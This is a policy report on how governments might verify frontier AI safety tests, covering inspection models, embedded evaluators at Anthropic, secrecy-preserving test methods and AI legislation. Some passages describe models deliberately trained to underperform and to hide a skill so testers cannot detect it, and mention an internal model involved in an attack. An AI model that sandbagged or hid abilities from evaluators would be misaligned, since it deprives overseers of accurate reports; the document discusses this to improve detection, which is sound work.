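An outside assessor working at OpenAI in June 2026 might have noticed the warning signs that the company missed. Amodei's proposals for such assessors and shared tests leave open who would employ the testers, which governments would believe them, and how much a company or a country would let them see.

Governments could set up one international agency to run the tests, or agree that national institutes will accept each other's results. They could also each test their own models by an agreed method and exchange summaries, or rely on private assessors inside the companies.

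### One agency for every country

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) is the usual model for a single inspectorate. Countries that have renounced nuclear weapons declare their nuclear material to it. Its inspectors then count, weigh and sample the material, and put seals and cameras on the stores. More than 180 countries have agreements of this kind. An AI agency would need its own expert staff and computers, security good enough for companies to trust it, and a treaty that gave it access to unreleased models.

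The comparison does not hold for the most important countries. The IAEA mainly inspects states without nuclear weapons, while the United States, China and the other recognised nuclear powers accept inspection only at civilian sites that they choose to offer. An AI agency would have to start with the leading powers, because they have most of the frontier models.

Governments also worry that inspectors may be spies. In 1999 American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used the UN inspections in Iraq to eavesdrop on Saddam Hussein's government. Chinese officials would remember that case if an agency asked to enter a Beijing laboratory, and American companies would worry equally about a Chinese inspector. Since the US government has rejected "a global regulatory scheme" for AI, a single agency is probably the least likely arrangement for now.

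### Institutes that accept each other's results

Aviation regulators avoid repeating each other's work. When the European regulator certifies a new Airbus, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) accepts much of that work under a formal agreement and concentrates on unusual features and differences between the two sets of rules. Europe does the same for American aircraft. Each side has to believe that the other is competent and honest.

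Other aviation regulators stopped relying on the FAA's judgment of the Boeing 737 MAX after it crashed twice in five months, killing 346 people. The FAA had let Boeing's own employees do much of the certification work. After the second crash, in March 2019, China grounded the aircraft first and Europe followed, both before the FAA acted. European regulators later ran their own test flights before letting it fly again. An agreement among AI institutes would likewise need to let a member stop accepting another's results.

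The nearest thing to such an agreement began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its ten founding members were Australia, Britain, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. In December 2025 the members, which did not include China, renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator.

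The network has published results from three joint exercises:

- In 2024 the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta, on general knowledge, false statements and multilingual ability. Minor differences in method affected the results.
- In 2025 members put more than 6,000 translated prompts to two open-weight models in ten languages, including Kiswahili, Farsi and Telugu. How safely a model behaved varied with the language.
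- Later in 2025 members tested AI agents for leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity. They concentrated on how to run such tests, and did not try to rank models.

None of these exercises covered biological weapons, and no member has promised to accept another member's assessment of a model. The exercises were useful mainly because they exposed disagreements about method before any rule depended on the results. AISI and CAISI have gone further with a joint cyber assessment of the Chinese model Kimi K3.

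### Testing at home, with blind checks

Each government could instead have its own institute test its own country's models and send the others a summary. Rivals would accept this arrangement most easily because no foreigner would enter a laboratory, but it is also the easiest to abuse. The BWC's annual declarations already work this way, and nobody checks them.

The chemical weapons treaty has a better system. The OPCW sends samples from inspections and investigations to laboratories in its member countries, including the United States, Russia and China. To qualify, a laboratory has to do well in three proficiency tests in a row. In each test, the organisers send it samples without telling it what they contain, and it has 15 days to identify the relevant chemicals. It fails if it reports a chemical that isn't there. Qualified laboratories must keep taking the tests. The OPCW sends each real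 sample to at least two of them, together with control samples.

Even this system can't prevent a government from disputing a result. In 2018 the OPCW sent material from the Salisbury poisoning to four laboratories. Sergei Lavrov, the Russian foreign minister, announced that a Swiss laboratory had found traces of a different agent, BZ. The OPCW replied that the substance had come from a control sample its own staff had prepared.

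For AI, organisers could send each institute several models, having secretly trained some of them to hide a harmless skill that stands in for a dangerous one. The institute would have to identify those models. With five models, for example, an institute that guessed would get all five right one time in 32, and would do so in three successive rounds about one time in 33,000.

But passing might be very hard. In a similar exercise that AISI held in 2025, one team trained some models to underperform deliberately, and a second team couldn't reliably identify them. If AISI's specialists struggle, many national institutes would probably fail, and treaty members could not rely on their reports that a model lacks an ability.

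Blind tests also measure only competence, so a government's institute could pass them and then send a false summary of its own country's model. Once the model is released, other governments could check part of the summary by buying access as ordinary customers and running the same tests. But they would be testing the version with safeguards switched on, and they could not check a model that the developer never released.

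The INHR/CNAS recommendations, which the UN's disarmament office posted with the papers for the BWC's December 2025 meeting, are closest to this arrangement. They call on governments to build their own capacity for red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses, and to each name one institution as a technical contact for other governments on AI and biology. Testers would use safe substitute experiments when confirming a risk in a laboratory might create something dangerous. They would also test models together with the robots and software connected to them, since a model that seems harmless alone may be harmful in an automated laboratory. The recommendations are cautious about international institutions and call only for dialogues to explore them.

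Some of the people who would have to agree on a common method have started to meet. NTI and Concordia AI, a Beijing-based AI safety organisation, have launched a new working group on evaluation practice, with technical advice from SecureBio. A notice of the group appears beside NTI's *International Experts Urge Collective Action to Address Emerging AIxBio Risks*. The members come from organisations in China, the European Union, Britain and the United States that build or run biological tests of AI models. They could settle questions such as whether a refusal counts as a wrong answer. The group does not appear to have published a common method yet, and its members cannot bind their governments.

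### Assessors inside the company

Of the four arrangements, only private assessors have recently gained much ground. Anthropic compares embedded evaluators with the examiners whom regulators station permanently inside the largest banks, because a big bank understands its own risks better than any outsider does. The company admits that the parallel is imperfect, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. One large difference is that a bank examiner works for the government, and the bank cannot choose its examiner.

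Before September 2026, outside assessors usually saw much less. When METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 before its release, it had ten business days of remote access and used five tasks. METR worked without pay, and Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR approved the final text. METR said it had not tried to verify whether the model complied with any threshold in Anthropic's policies.

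*Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the pledge Amodei made on 12 September would also let embedded evaluators publish without Anthropic's editorial control. Six days later, Anthropic named Accenture, a large consulting firm, as an embedded evaluator. Accenture's AI business, Faculty, will test models and their safeguards and assess alignment. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years, and acknowledges that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report.

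METR followed on 15 October. Six of its staff now have company computers, office space and access to Anthropic's internal tools. Anthropic employees may talk to them as they would to a colleague who works on alignment risk, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). The METR staff cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or the architecture of the models. Anthropic fears the architecture could leak because evaluators may also work for its competitors, though Clubic reports that it will consider sharing details for a strong enough reason.

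Anthropic has sorted its evaluators into three tiers:

| Tier | Access | Right to publish |
|---|---|---|
| First (SecureBio) | A narrow investigation | Only with Anthropic's approval |
| Second | More information | Without approval, but Anthropic can require redactions |
| Third (METR) | Similar to an employee's | Much the same as in the second tier |

The biological specialists are therefore in the tier with the fewest rights. SecureBio is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, and Anthropic will consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom afterwards, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Biological findings need more care because they can be dangerous to publish, unlike most findings about office procedures. But a company that can refuse publication can also suppress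 an embarrassing result that wouldn't help anyone make a weapon.

OpenAI quickly promised to match Anthropic's commitment, and both companies then signed the White House accord, which calls for independent reviews. OpenAI does not appear to have published terms comparable to Anthropic's by early December, and no evaluator has reported from inside OpenAI under its promise. The outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack came before the promise.

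### What the assessors have reported

METR published two reports on 5 November. One used interviews with staff and data about unreleased models to estimate how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR concluded that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to the use of AI, though with much uncertainty.

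Readers can't check most of the reasoning in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which discloses at the start that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, but some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they hid.

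Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a post that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing exactly what drives the speed-up would show other developers how to go faster and so increase the risks that worried METR. The argument is reasonable, but it is also convenient for a company with trade secrets. Without seeing the evidence, outsiders cannot tell how far the redactions were meant to limit those risks and how far to protect the secrets.

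METR's other November report, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), covers part of Anthropic's August risk report. METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold.

An assessor had publicly contradicted Anthropic before. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the company's February risk report and found its evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied on a small survey of its staff and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still accepted the company's conclusion that the risk was very low, because other evidence supported it. It published both its original review and an updated one, so readers could see what changed after the company responded.

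These reports are good evidence that METR is willing to criticise a company that gives it access. They are weaker evidence about embedded evaluation, because McCandlish said the study of research speed was separate from the embedded programme and began well before it. The six evaluators do not appear to have published a report of their own yet. METR has promised to describe the scope, access and limits of the work, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*.

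### What each side has to hide

The dispute over redactions concerned one company's trade secrets. Testing between rival governments would involve at least three kinds of secrets, including one held by the testers.

A good set of biological test questions shows where weapons-makers get stuck, and the answers may show how to get past those steps. Even a harmless set loses its value if it leaks, because developers can train their models on it. Testers therefore do not want to give their questions to developers, and especially not to foreign governments.

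The developer's main secret is the model's weights. Training them may have cost hundreds of millions of dollars, but a thief can copy them in hours. Most capability tests need only remote access, so the tester never holds the weights. Testers need much closer access to read a model's internal activity or to train it further to bring out hidden abilities.

The last thing to keep secret is the test results. A rival can use a high score on a cyber range to choose which model to steal or imitate, and may infer from a low one that a competitor has fallen behind. Rivals can run many of the tests themselves on a model already on sale, so secrecy matters most for models that a company keeps for internal use or a government keeps for its armed forces.

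How much a developer needs to hide seems to depend on the subject. In early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models for a pilot study of misaligned agents. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states that, except where noted, no further redactions mattered to its conclusions. The outcome was very different in the November study of research speed, where the evidence was close to the companies' most valuable trade secrets. Biology might fall between the two, with both public-safety and commercial reasons to withhold details.

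### Ways to test without revealing everything

*Testing at the developer's premises* protects the model's weights, and METR's work at Anthropic shows that companies will accept it from an assessor they trust. But the developer owns the computers, so it could record the questions or substitute a weaker model. A contract may be enough to prevent this between friendly parties. No government is known to have let a rival's officials test an unreleased model this way.

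*Sealed computing environments* would let the developer hide its model from the tester and the tester hide its questions from the developer. Some modern chips can run a program in encrypted memory that even the computer's owner cannot read. In a test, the chip would first prove to both sides which program it was running. If that was the agreed program, the developer would release the key to its encrypted model, and the tester would release the key to its encrypted questions. The program would then run the test, report only the agreed result and erase the rest.

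OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software, has tried this with Anthropic and AISI. The pilot used an old public model and public biology questions instead of real secrets, so it showed that the method can work but not that anyone would trust it with a frontier model.

Rival countries would have particular trouble trusting a sealed test environment. The leading chips come from American companies, and a Chinese developer would have to believe that the US government could not access the test. In 2025 university researchers showed that someone with physical access to a server could extract the keys that prove a sealed environment is genuine, and the owner of the data centre always has physical access. A sealed test also has to run automatically. Testers often get the best performance from a model by watching it fail and adjusting their approach, which they could not do if they saw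 only the final result.

*Sharing methods but not questions* is already common. AISI publishes Inspect, its software for running tests, and other institutes can use it with their own questions. But two sets of questions will differ in difficulty. Suppose one open-weight model scores 40 per cent on Britain's secret questions and 60 per cent on China's. With a shared threshold of 50 per cent, the same model would fall below the threshold in Britain and above it in China. The institutes could correct for this by testing the same reference model and reporting how far each new model exceeds it, though a model may improve on some questions much more than on others.

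*Sharing only pass or fail* reveals the least. Between 1996 and 2002, the United States, Russia and the IAEA worked on a similar way to check plutonium from dismantled warheads without revealing how the warheads were built. Their engineers built prototypes in which a detector measured a closed container and the inspector saw only a red or green light. The governments never used the system. No governments are known to exchange AI results in this form either, although companies that publish only which of their own levels a model has reached come close.

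Governments would have to fix the threshold in advance. If a rival could choose a new threshold for each question, it could ask whether the model scores above 50 per cent, then above 25 or 75, and halve the possible range with each answer. Seven answers would reveal the score to within one percentage point.

| Method | Main secret it protects | Used for AI so far |
|---|---|---|
| Tests at the developer's premises | The weights | Yes, by assessors whom the company accepted |
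| Sealed computing environment | The weights and the questions | A pilot with stand-in data |
| Shared methods, separate questions | The questions | Yes, among friendly institutes |
| Pass or fail only | The detailed results | Not between governments |

Officials would still need the details even if less were published. *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) describes a 2025 roundtable where experts suggested splitting biological results, with the findings going to the public and the sensitive details going to a selected group through protected channels. Assessors already do something like this internally. METR (2026), for example, sorts information into six levels of confidentiality and keeps the most sensitive material from most of its staff. The harder decision for a treaty is whether to include a rival country's officials in the selected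 group.

### Who pays, who publishes and who can be sent away

Accenture is in an awkward position because Anthropic funds its evaluation work directly and is also its supplier, with more of Anthropic's coding tool in use at Accenture than at any other customer (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*). Anthropic would prefer the money to come from a pool or from governments, but neither source exists yet. METR accepts no payment for its evaluations, but companies give it access and tokens, according to its *Featured Research*. An unpaid assessor can still be dependent, since a company could end much of its work by withholding access.

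Experiments on other kinds of inspection suggest that how inspectors are paid matters a lot. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution, and the auditors tended to report readings just below the legal limit. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues (2013) worked with the regulator to try a different system at some of the factories. The new system assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool and sent a second team to repeat some of the measurements. Auditors under this system were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories cut their pollution.

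Frontier companies could pay into a similar pool and let someone else choose the evaluators. At present the companies choose, which is one reason experts quoted by CNA doubt the evaluators' independence. Random assignment would be harder than in Gujarat, because very few organisations can test a frontier model, whereas Gujarat had many qualified auditors. A conflict of interest would also be harder to spot in AI testing than in Gujarat, where a second team could measure the same chimney.

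Reviewers' right to publish is still under negotiation. Shortly before METR's arrangement became public, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish. CNA carried a later report that Anthropic had become more open. METR asked all developers to allow private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access. Anthropic's terms partly meet these requests. It cannot veto METR's findings, its redactions must fall into narrow categories set in advance, and METR may tell the public if it thinks a redaction is unjustified. The value of such a statement depends on how specific METR can be, since it is not allowed to reveal what the company removed.

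An evaluator has a reason to soften its criticism if the company can remove it. Anthropic describes evaluators' access as permanent, but it rests on private agreements, and the company can presumably withdraw it. Amodei has since proposed writing embedded evaluators into legislation, which could make them harder to remove.

Governments can also remove international inspectors. North Korea expelled the IAEA's inspectors in 2002 and again in 2009. In 2023, Iran used its right to object to individual inspectors to bar about a third of the agency's most experienced inspectors there, and the inspections continued with less expertise. A treaty on AI testing might let a government or company reject a particular evaluator but require it to accept another of equal skill within a fixed time, with everyone else told of the rejection. Repeated rejections would still delay the tests, and a few weeks may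 be enough for a company to release its model.

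## Turning test results into enforceable rules

Outside evaluators can report that a model is dangerous, but only a government can stop a company from releasing it anyway. Legislators in Europe and the United States have begun to attach legal duties to testing. They disagree about which models to cover, when to test them and what should happen if a model does badly.

Suppose, as an illustration, that a company with revenue of €200 million a year has trained a general-purpose model using 4 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A month before the planned release, evaluators find that the model exceeds the agreed level on a biological test. (A model fails this kind of test by doing too well.)

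### Whether any rule covers the model

Legislators have mostly used computing power and company size to decide which AI developers have duties. A 2025 bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would require government testing of any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. A June 2026 House draft put its strictest duties on frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework (2026), published the same month, combined both kinds of threshold.

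| Law or proposal | Models or developers covered | The imagined model |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, strictest duties for general-purpose models | More than 10²⁵ operations, or chosen by the European Commission for their abilities | Covered |
| California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, main duties | More than 10²⁶ operations and over $500 million in revenue | Not covered |
| Hawley-Blumenthal bill | More than 10²⁶ operations | Not covered |
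| House draft, strictest duties | Frontier developers with over $500 million in revenue | Not covered |
| Anthropic's framework | More than 10²⁵ operations, and either over $500 million in AI revenue or over $1 billion a year in AI research spending | Not covered, unless the company spends far more than it earns |

These thresholds spare start-ups and are easy to apply, because a developer knows its computing power and revenue before any test. But neither number measures danger, so a specialised biological tool can fall below every threshold in the table. Evo 2 used too little computing power to reach any of the thresholds set in operations, its developers include a university and a non-profit institute, and the EU's duties apply to general-purpose models.

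A threshold based on tested ability would fit the risk better than one based on computing, but a regulator can't know which models exceed it until someone has tested them. A practical compromise would be to give every model above a low computing threshold a short, cheap test, and fully test only those that score high. Anthropic expects that a threshold based on ability may become necessary as dangerous models take less computing to train.

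### When to test, and what a failure triggers

Most rules tie testing to a model's release, because that is when the public gains access. But thieves can steal a model's weights before then, and the model that led the attack on Hugging Face was one OpenAI used internally. In his November essay, Amodei therefore asks for a risk assessment whenever a company starts training a new frontier model or using one internally, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*.

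The earliest tests are the least informative because a half-trained model will change. A regulator could use an early result to require better protection of the model's weights, but wait to decide on release until evaluators have tested the finished version.

Under Anthropic's framework, the imagined model's high score would not itself be a violation. The agency would assess whether the model still posed a significant risk of catastrophe as deployed, with its safeguards working. The company could add filters and vetted access for biologists, have an evaluator check them, and release the model. If the safeguards were inadequate, the agency could seek fines, a ban on releasing further models until the company corrected the problem, or, in extreme cases, limits on models already in use.

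Failing to file a required report would also count as a violation, as would giving evaluators too little time or access. A regulator can prove that a report is missing much more easily than it can prove that a model is dangerous.

Anthropic suggests that, as one guard against overreach, the agency might have to sue for any remedy. If the danger were imminent, the agency could issue an order immediately, but the order would lapse unless a court upheld it within a set period. The developer could also ask for fast judicial review. The imagined company might have a good case on appeal if the evaluators had made only ten runs, too few to judge a model close to the threshold. A judge could reasonably order 100 more runs.

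The framework gives nobody, including the public and foreign governments, a way to appeal a decision to approve a model. An evaluator could still publish its disagreement with a company's risk report.

### The suspension of June 2026

The US government stopped two released models in June 2026 without any such procedure. Days after Amodei proposed that governments be able to block dangerous models, the Commerce Department issued an export-control order on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order required Anthropic to keep foreign nationals, including some of its own staff, from using them, and the company responded by switching off both models worldwide, according to Outlook Business' *US Lifts Export Ban on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable* (2026).

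The government was concerned about cyber misuse. Anthropic said it had examined a demonstration of the alleged way around its safeguards and found only minor weaknesses, similar to those in other public models. Two weeks later the government let some US organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure use Mythos 5 again. MeriTalk's *Commerce Lifts Export Restrictions on Anthropic AI Models* reports that the government lifted the controls entirely on 30 June, after Anthropic had developed new filters and promised the government access to models before release.

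The Indian Express' *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) called this the first major use of export-control law against AI models rather than chips. The episode shows that a government can stop a hosted model within a day. But because there was no published threshold, neither customers nor competitors could tell what a model had to do to avoid the same treatment. OpenAI had limited the launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Its CEO, Sam Altman, accepted extensive safety testing but disliked "the government picking the customers", as quoted in CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*.

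### The rules in force or signed

The EU's AI Act gives regulators the strongest formal powers. Its duties for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the computing threshold, test the model, reduce serious risks, protect the model's weights and report serious incidents. The Commission's AI Office can demand documents, run its own evaluation, and order a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The company can challenge these decisions in the EU's courts. But developers do not need approval before releasing a model, and lawyers disagree about how far the Act covers models that a company uses only internally.

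California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, relies on disclosure. Large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it, report on each new model, and tell the state about critical incidents, normally within 15 days. They must also send the state summaries of the risks from internal use. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, imposes similar duties and sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei lists these two laws and Illinois's SB 315 among the transparency laws that Anthropic supported and that he now considers insufficient.

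On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press described it as an agreement to "self-police". The accord calls for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company, but no court can enforce it. A company that falsely claimed to follow it might still face action for misleading customers or investors.

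| Rule | What it requires | Who checks | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Testing, risk reduction, security, incident reports | The Commission's AI Office | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and possible withdrawal of the model |
| California's SB 53 | A published safety framework, model reports, incident reports | The state emergency office receives reports, and the attorney general can sue | Up to $1 million per violation |
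| New York's RAISE Act | Much the same, with faster incident reports | An office in the state's financial regulator, and the attorney general | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for later violations |
| White House Accord | Internal controls, an outside auditor, a board committee | The company and its auditor | None in law |

A company with $50 billion in annual revenue earns $1 million in less than 11 minutes, so a single $1 million fine in California would hardly affect it. The EU's maximum fine for the same company would be $1.5 billion. The House draft proposed fines of up to $1 million per violation per day, or up to $365 million for one violation that lasted a year.

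Disclosure can also become a formality. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (thezvi) complains that Anthropic wrote one framework to satisfy SB 53 and kept another to guide its own decisions. If a law punishes companies for breaking their published promises, they also have a reason to promise little.

If the imagined model were released in California, the state could not act on the test result, because the model and the company fall below the thresholds for SB 53's main duties. Even a larger company would only have to publish its assessment. The European Commission could order the model off the EU market.

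### What Amodei and OpenAI have proposed

Amodei's June essay compares frontier models to aircraft and proposes that qualified third parties test them for biological, cyber and loss-of-control risks, and for automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block or reverse a release that posed unacceptable risk in those areas.

Anthropic's lobbyists then took a narrower version to Congress. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that under the October draft, the government could block a model only if a disaster causing more than $1 billion in damage, or leaving more than 50 people dead or badly hurt, was foreseeable and imminent. The Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington for the order, and no other agency could suspend a model. Evaluators would have 72 hours to report an imminent risk to the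 department.

The word "imminent" would be hard to apply to biological weapons. A cyberattack can follow within hours of a model's release, but someone who gets help with a pathogen still has months of laboratory work ahead. The regulator of the imagined model would have a high test score but no known attacker, and a judge might well consider the danger too remote. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI found the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the rival FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte introduced in the House in July. That bill also requires an "imminent catastrophic risk", but it would let the commerce secretary directly suspend or restrict a company's development work, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026).

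Amodei's essay of 30 November asks for more than the October draft. He sets out five principles for a law covering frontier companies only, which Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) lists:

1. Companies assess risks before training, internal use and release, and publish serious incidents.
2. Government bodies or licensed third parties test and audit models, and officials can stop their training, internal use or release.
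3. Every frontier company admits embedded evaluators.
4. A company waits 60 to 90 days before it uses a much more capable model to improve the next generation, and an agency can extend the wait.
5. Officials can halt models that reach a set level of ability without matching safety and security.

Safety research would be exempt from the waiting period. Anthropic is itself trying a 14-day one, about a quarter of the shortest period Amodei wants in law. For the fifth principle, he would have a qualified agency such as CAISI set the levels, but Diario TI notes that he proposes no values. That leaves the hardest part of a biological rule undecided.

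Anthropic has also been inconsistent about state laws. The October draft would override some of them, while the November essay calls for a federal law that is mainly a minimum states can exceed. The June framework may reconcile the two, since it would allow a narrow override if the federal rules are at least as strong as the framework's own strongest proposals. Bullock's comparison suggests that the draft may not meet that condition. Amodei is clearer that a company that obeys the regulations should still be liable for harm it causes by failing to take reasonable care.

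OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules on 9 September, Reuters reported. On the day of Amodei's second essay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, went further and proposed flexible limits on how far AI systems may exceed human intelligence, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Governments would need to accept a measure of general intelligence for such a limit, and they do not yet have an accepted measure for biology.

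By early December, Congress had not passed any of these proposals. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that Obernolte hoped for a committee hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and a possible floor vote in December. The bill would replace the frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois with federal rules. Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November, and Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) write in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that it is unclear what the Democrats will do about AI.

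### Whether strict rules favour the largest companies

Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, objects that Amodei's rules would let established companies write the terms and keep others out, because those companies can afford large legal teams. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) also reports his complaint that Amodei explains at length how to align AI but not how to align the officials who could switch it off. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* had predicted in June that people would accuse Anthropic of trying to lock in its dominance.

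There is evidence from other industries that regulation can make a market more concentrated. Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg found that after the EU's privacy law took effect in 2018, websites cut the number of outside technology suppliers they used by about 15 per cent, and the market for those suppliers became about 17 per cent more concentrated, mostly to Google's benefit.

Supporters of the AI proposals reply that the duties would fall only on the largest developers, whereas the privacy law applied to small firms too. That is a good reply for a start-up with no frontier model, but it is less convincing for a company approaching the threshold, which would take on the full cost just as it became a serious competitor. Fines can also weigh more heavily on smaller companies. The EU's ceiling of €15 million is 7.5 per cent of the imagined company's revenue, while a giant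 risks at most 3 per cent.

Large companies could also benefit from details such as which evaluators qualify and which state laws are overridden. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* points out that Anthropic, which wrote the draft, is one of the companies it would regulate. The draft would also let companies pay their evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the result. A similar arrangement produced false pollution readings in Gujarat. Anthropic's own June framework preferred pooled or government funding and suggested randomly assigning evaluators in important cases.

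Le Pogam's point about officials is weaker, because the June framework limits their discretion through court review and a list of specific violations. President Trump made the opposite objection, that strong regulation would drive the companies "into oblivion and bankruptcy". The two objections can't both be right about the same rule, and a public draft with firm numbers would make each easier to judge.

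### Penalties between states

A national regulator can fine a company, but a government that breaks an international ban has no regulator above it. Other governments can withhold goods, close their markets, impose sanctions or go to the Security Council.

Amodei's June essay proposes a coalition of democracies that shares advanced chips among its members and denies them to adversaries. Other countries could join by accepting its standards. Being denied chips would matter to a country that wanted to train frontier models, but much less to one developing a biological weapon, since a single server can train a useful biological model. The United States already restricts chip sales to China for strategic reasons, so Beijing would have little reason to fear losing chips it can't buy. Washington would therefore have to offer to relax the controls if China complied.

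Ryan (2026), in *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies*, argues that a closed group can provide neither verification nor legitimacy. Inspectors need access to places where the risks are, including rival countries, and governments are more likely to obey rules they helped write. He would give the power to restrict the most dangerous systems to a body with wider membership. Powerful governments are unlikely to accept that body's authority over them, which is the same obstacle that has limited the BWC.

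Governments have sometimes imposed penalties over biological weapons:

| Measure | Use over biological weapons |
|---|---|
| Denial of goods | In 2020 the United States restricted exports to Russian military institutes that it linked to a biological weapons programme |
| Closing a market to AI models | Never |
| National sanctions for using weapons | A 1991 US law covers chemical and biological weapons, but Washington has applied it only over chemical ones, including Russia's use of a nerve agent in 2018 |
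| Security Council sanctions | Iraq, after the 1991 Gulf War |
| Article VI complaint under the BWC | Russia's in 2022, which the Council rejected |

Iraq is the only government that the Security Council has put under heavy sanctions partly because of biological weapons. The Council imposed the sanctions in 1990 over the invasion of Kuwait, and in 1991 it made disarmament a condition for lifting the ban on Iraqi oil exports. Iraq had just lost a war and had no permanent member willing to protect it. The Soviet Union ran a far larger programme in breach of the BWC but faced no sanctions for it. The American and British governments dealt with Moscow privately.

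A permanent member of the UN Security Council can veto a penalty against itself or an ally. In February 2017 Russia and China vetoed sanctions on Syria over chemical weapons, although international investigators had attributed attacks to Syrian forces. The United States, China and Russia could each veto a penalty for violating an AI agreement in the same way.

Negotiators have found one way around the veto. Under the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, UN sanctions would return automatically after a complaint unless the Council voted to keep them suspended. A permanent member could therefore use its veto to bring the sanctions back, but not to block them. Britain, France and Germany used this "snapback" in 2025. Russia and China refused to recognise the result, so the procedure formally restored the sanctions but did not make every major power enforce them. An AI agreement could copy this procedure,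 but the permanent members would have to accept in advance that it applied to them, which Iran's negotiating partners never had to do.

### Models that nobody can recall

If the imagined company ran its model on its own computers, the Commission could order it to switch the model off. If it had published the weights, an order would only stop new downloads from the company's site, and existing copies would stay in use. A regulator's only real chance to act is therefore before publication.

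Existing law does little to account for this. The EU exempts open-source models from some paperwork unless they pose systemic risk. California treats publishing weights as one way of deploying a model, so a large developer has to issue the same report for an open model as for a hosted one. Neither the EU nor California requires approval before the weights are published.

Open-weight models also limit how long a rule for closed models can protect anyone. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in late 2025 that open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by about three months on average. Amodei wrote in November 2026 that US developers are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese developers, who publish many of the leading open models. Claude Mythos Preview first finished AISI's 32-step network attack in April 2026. Less than six months later, in late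 September, anyone could download Kimi K3, which had also finished it.

Suppose a regulator blocks a closed model on 1 January because of its biological abilities. An open model could match it by April if open models lag closed ones by three months, or by the following January if they lag by 12. The rule protects the public for roughly the length of the lag, unless it also slows open developers. It might slow them somewhat, because some of them train on closed models' answers and could not collect them from a blocked model.

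A few months would be useful if governments were ready to use them. Anthropic's framework recommends better disease surveillance, stockpiles and protected infrastructure, but warns that these take years to build. Governments that started only after a failed test would run out of time.

Testing open-weight models before release would close part of the gap. Evaluators would have to remove the model's refusals and train it further on biological data, as a hostile user could, and then judge what it could do. A developer whose model failed could still offer it as a hosted service.

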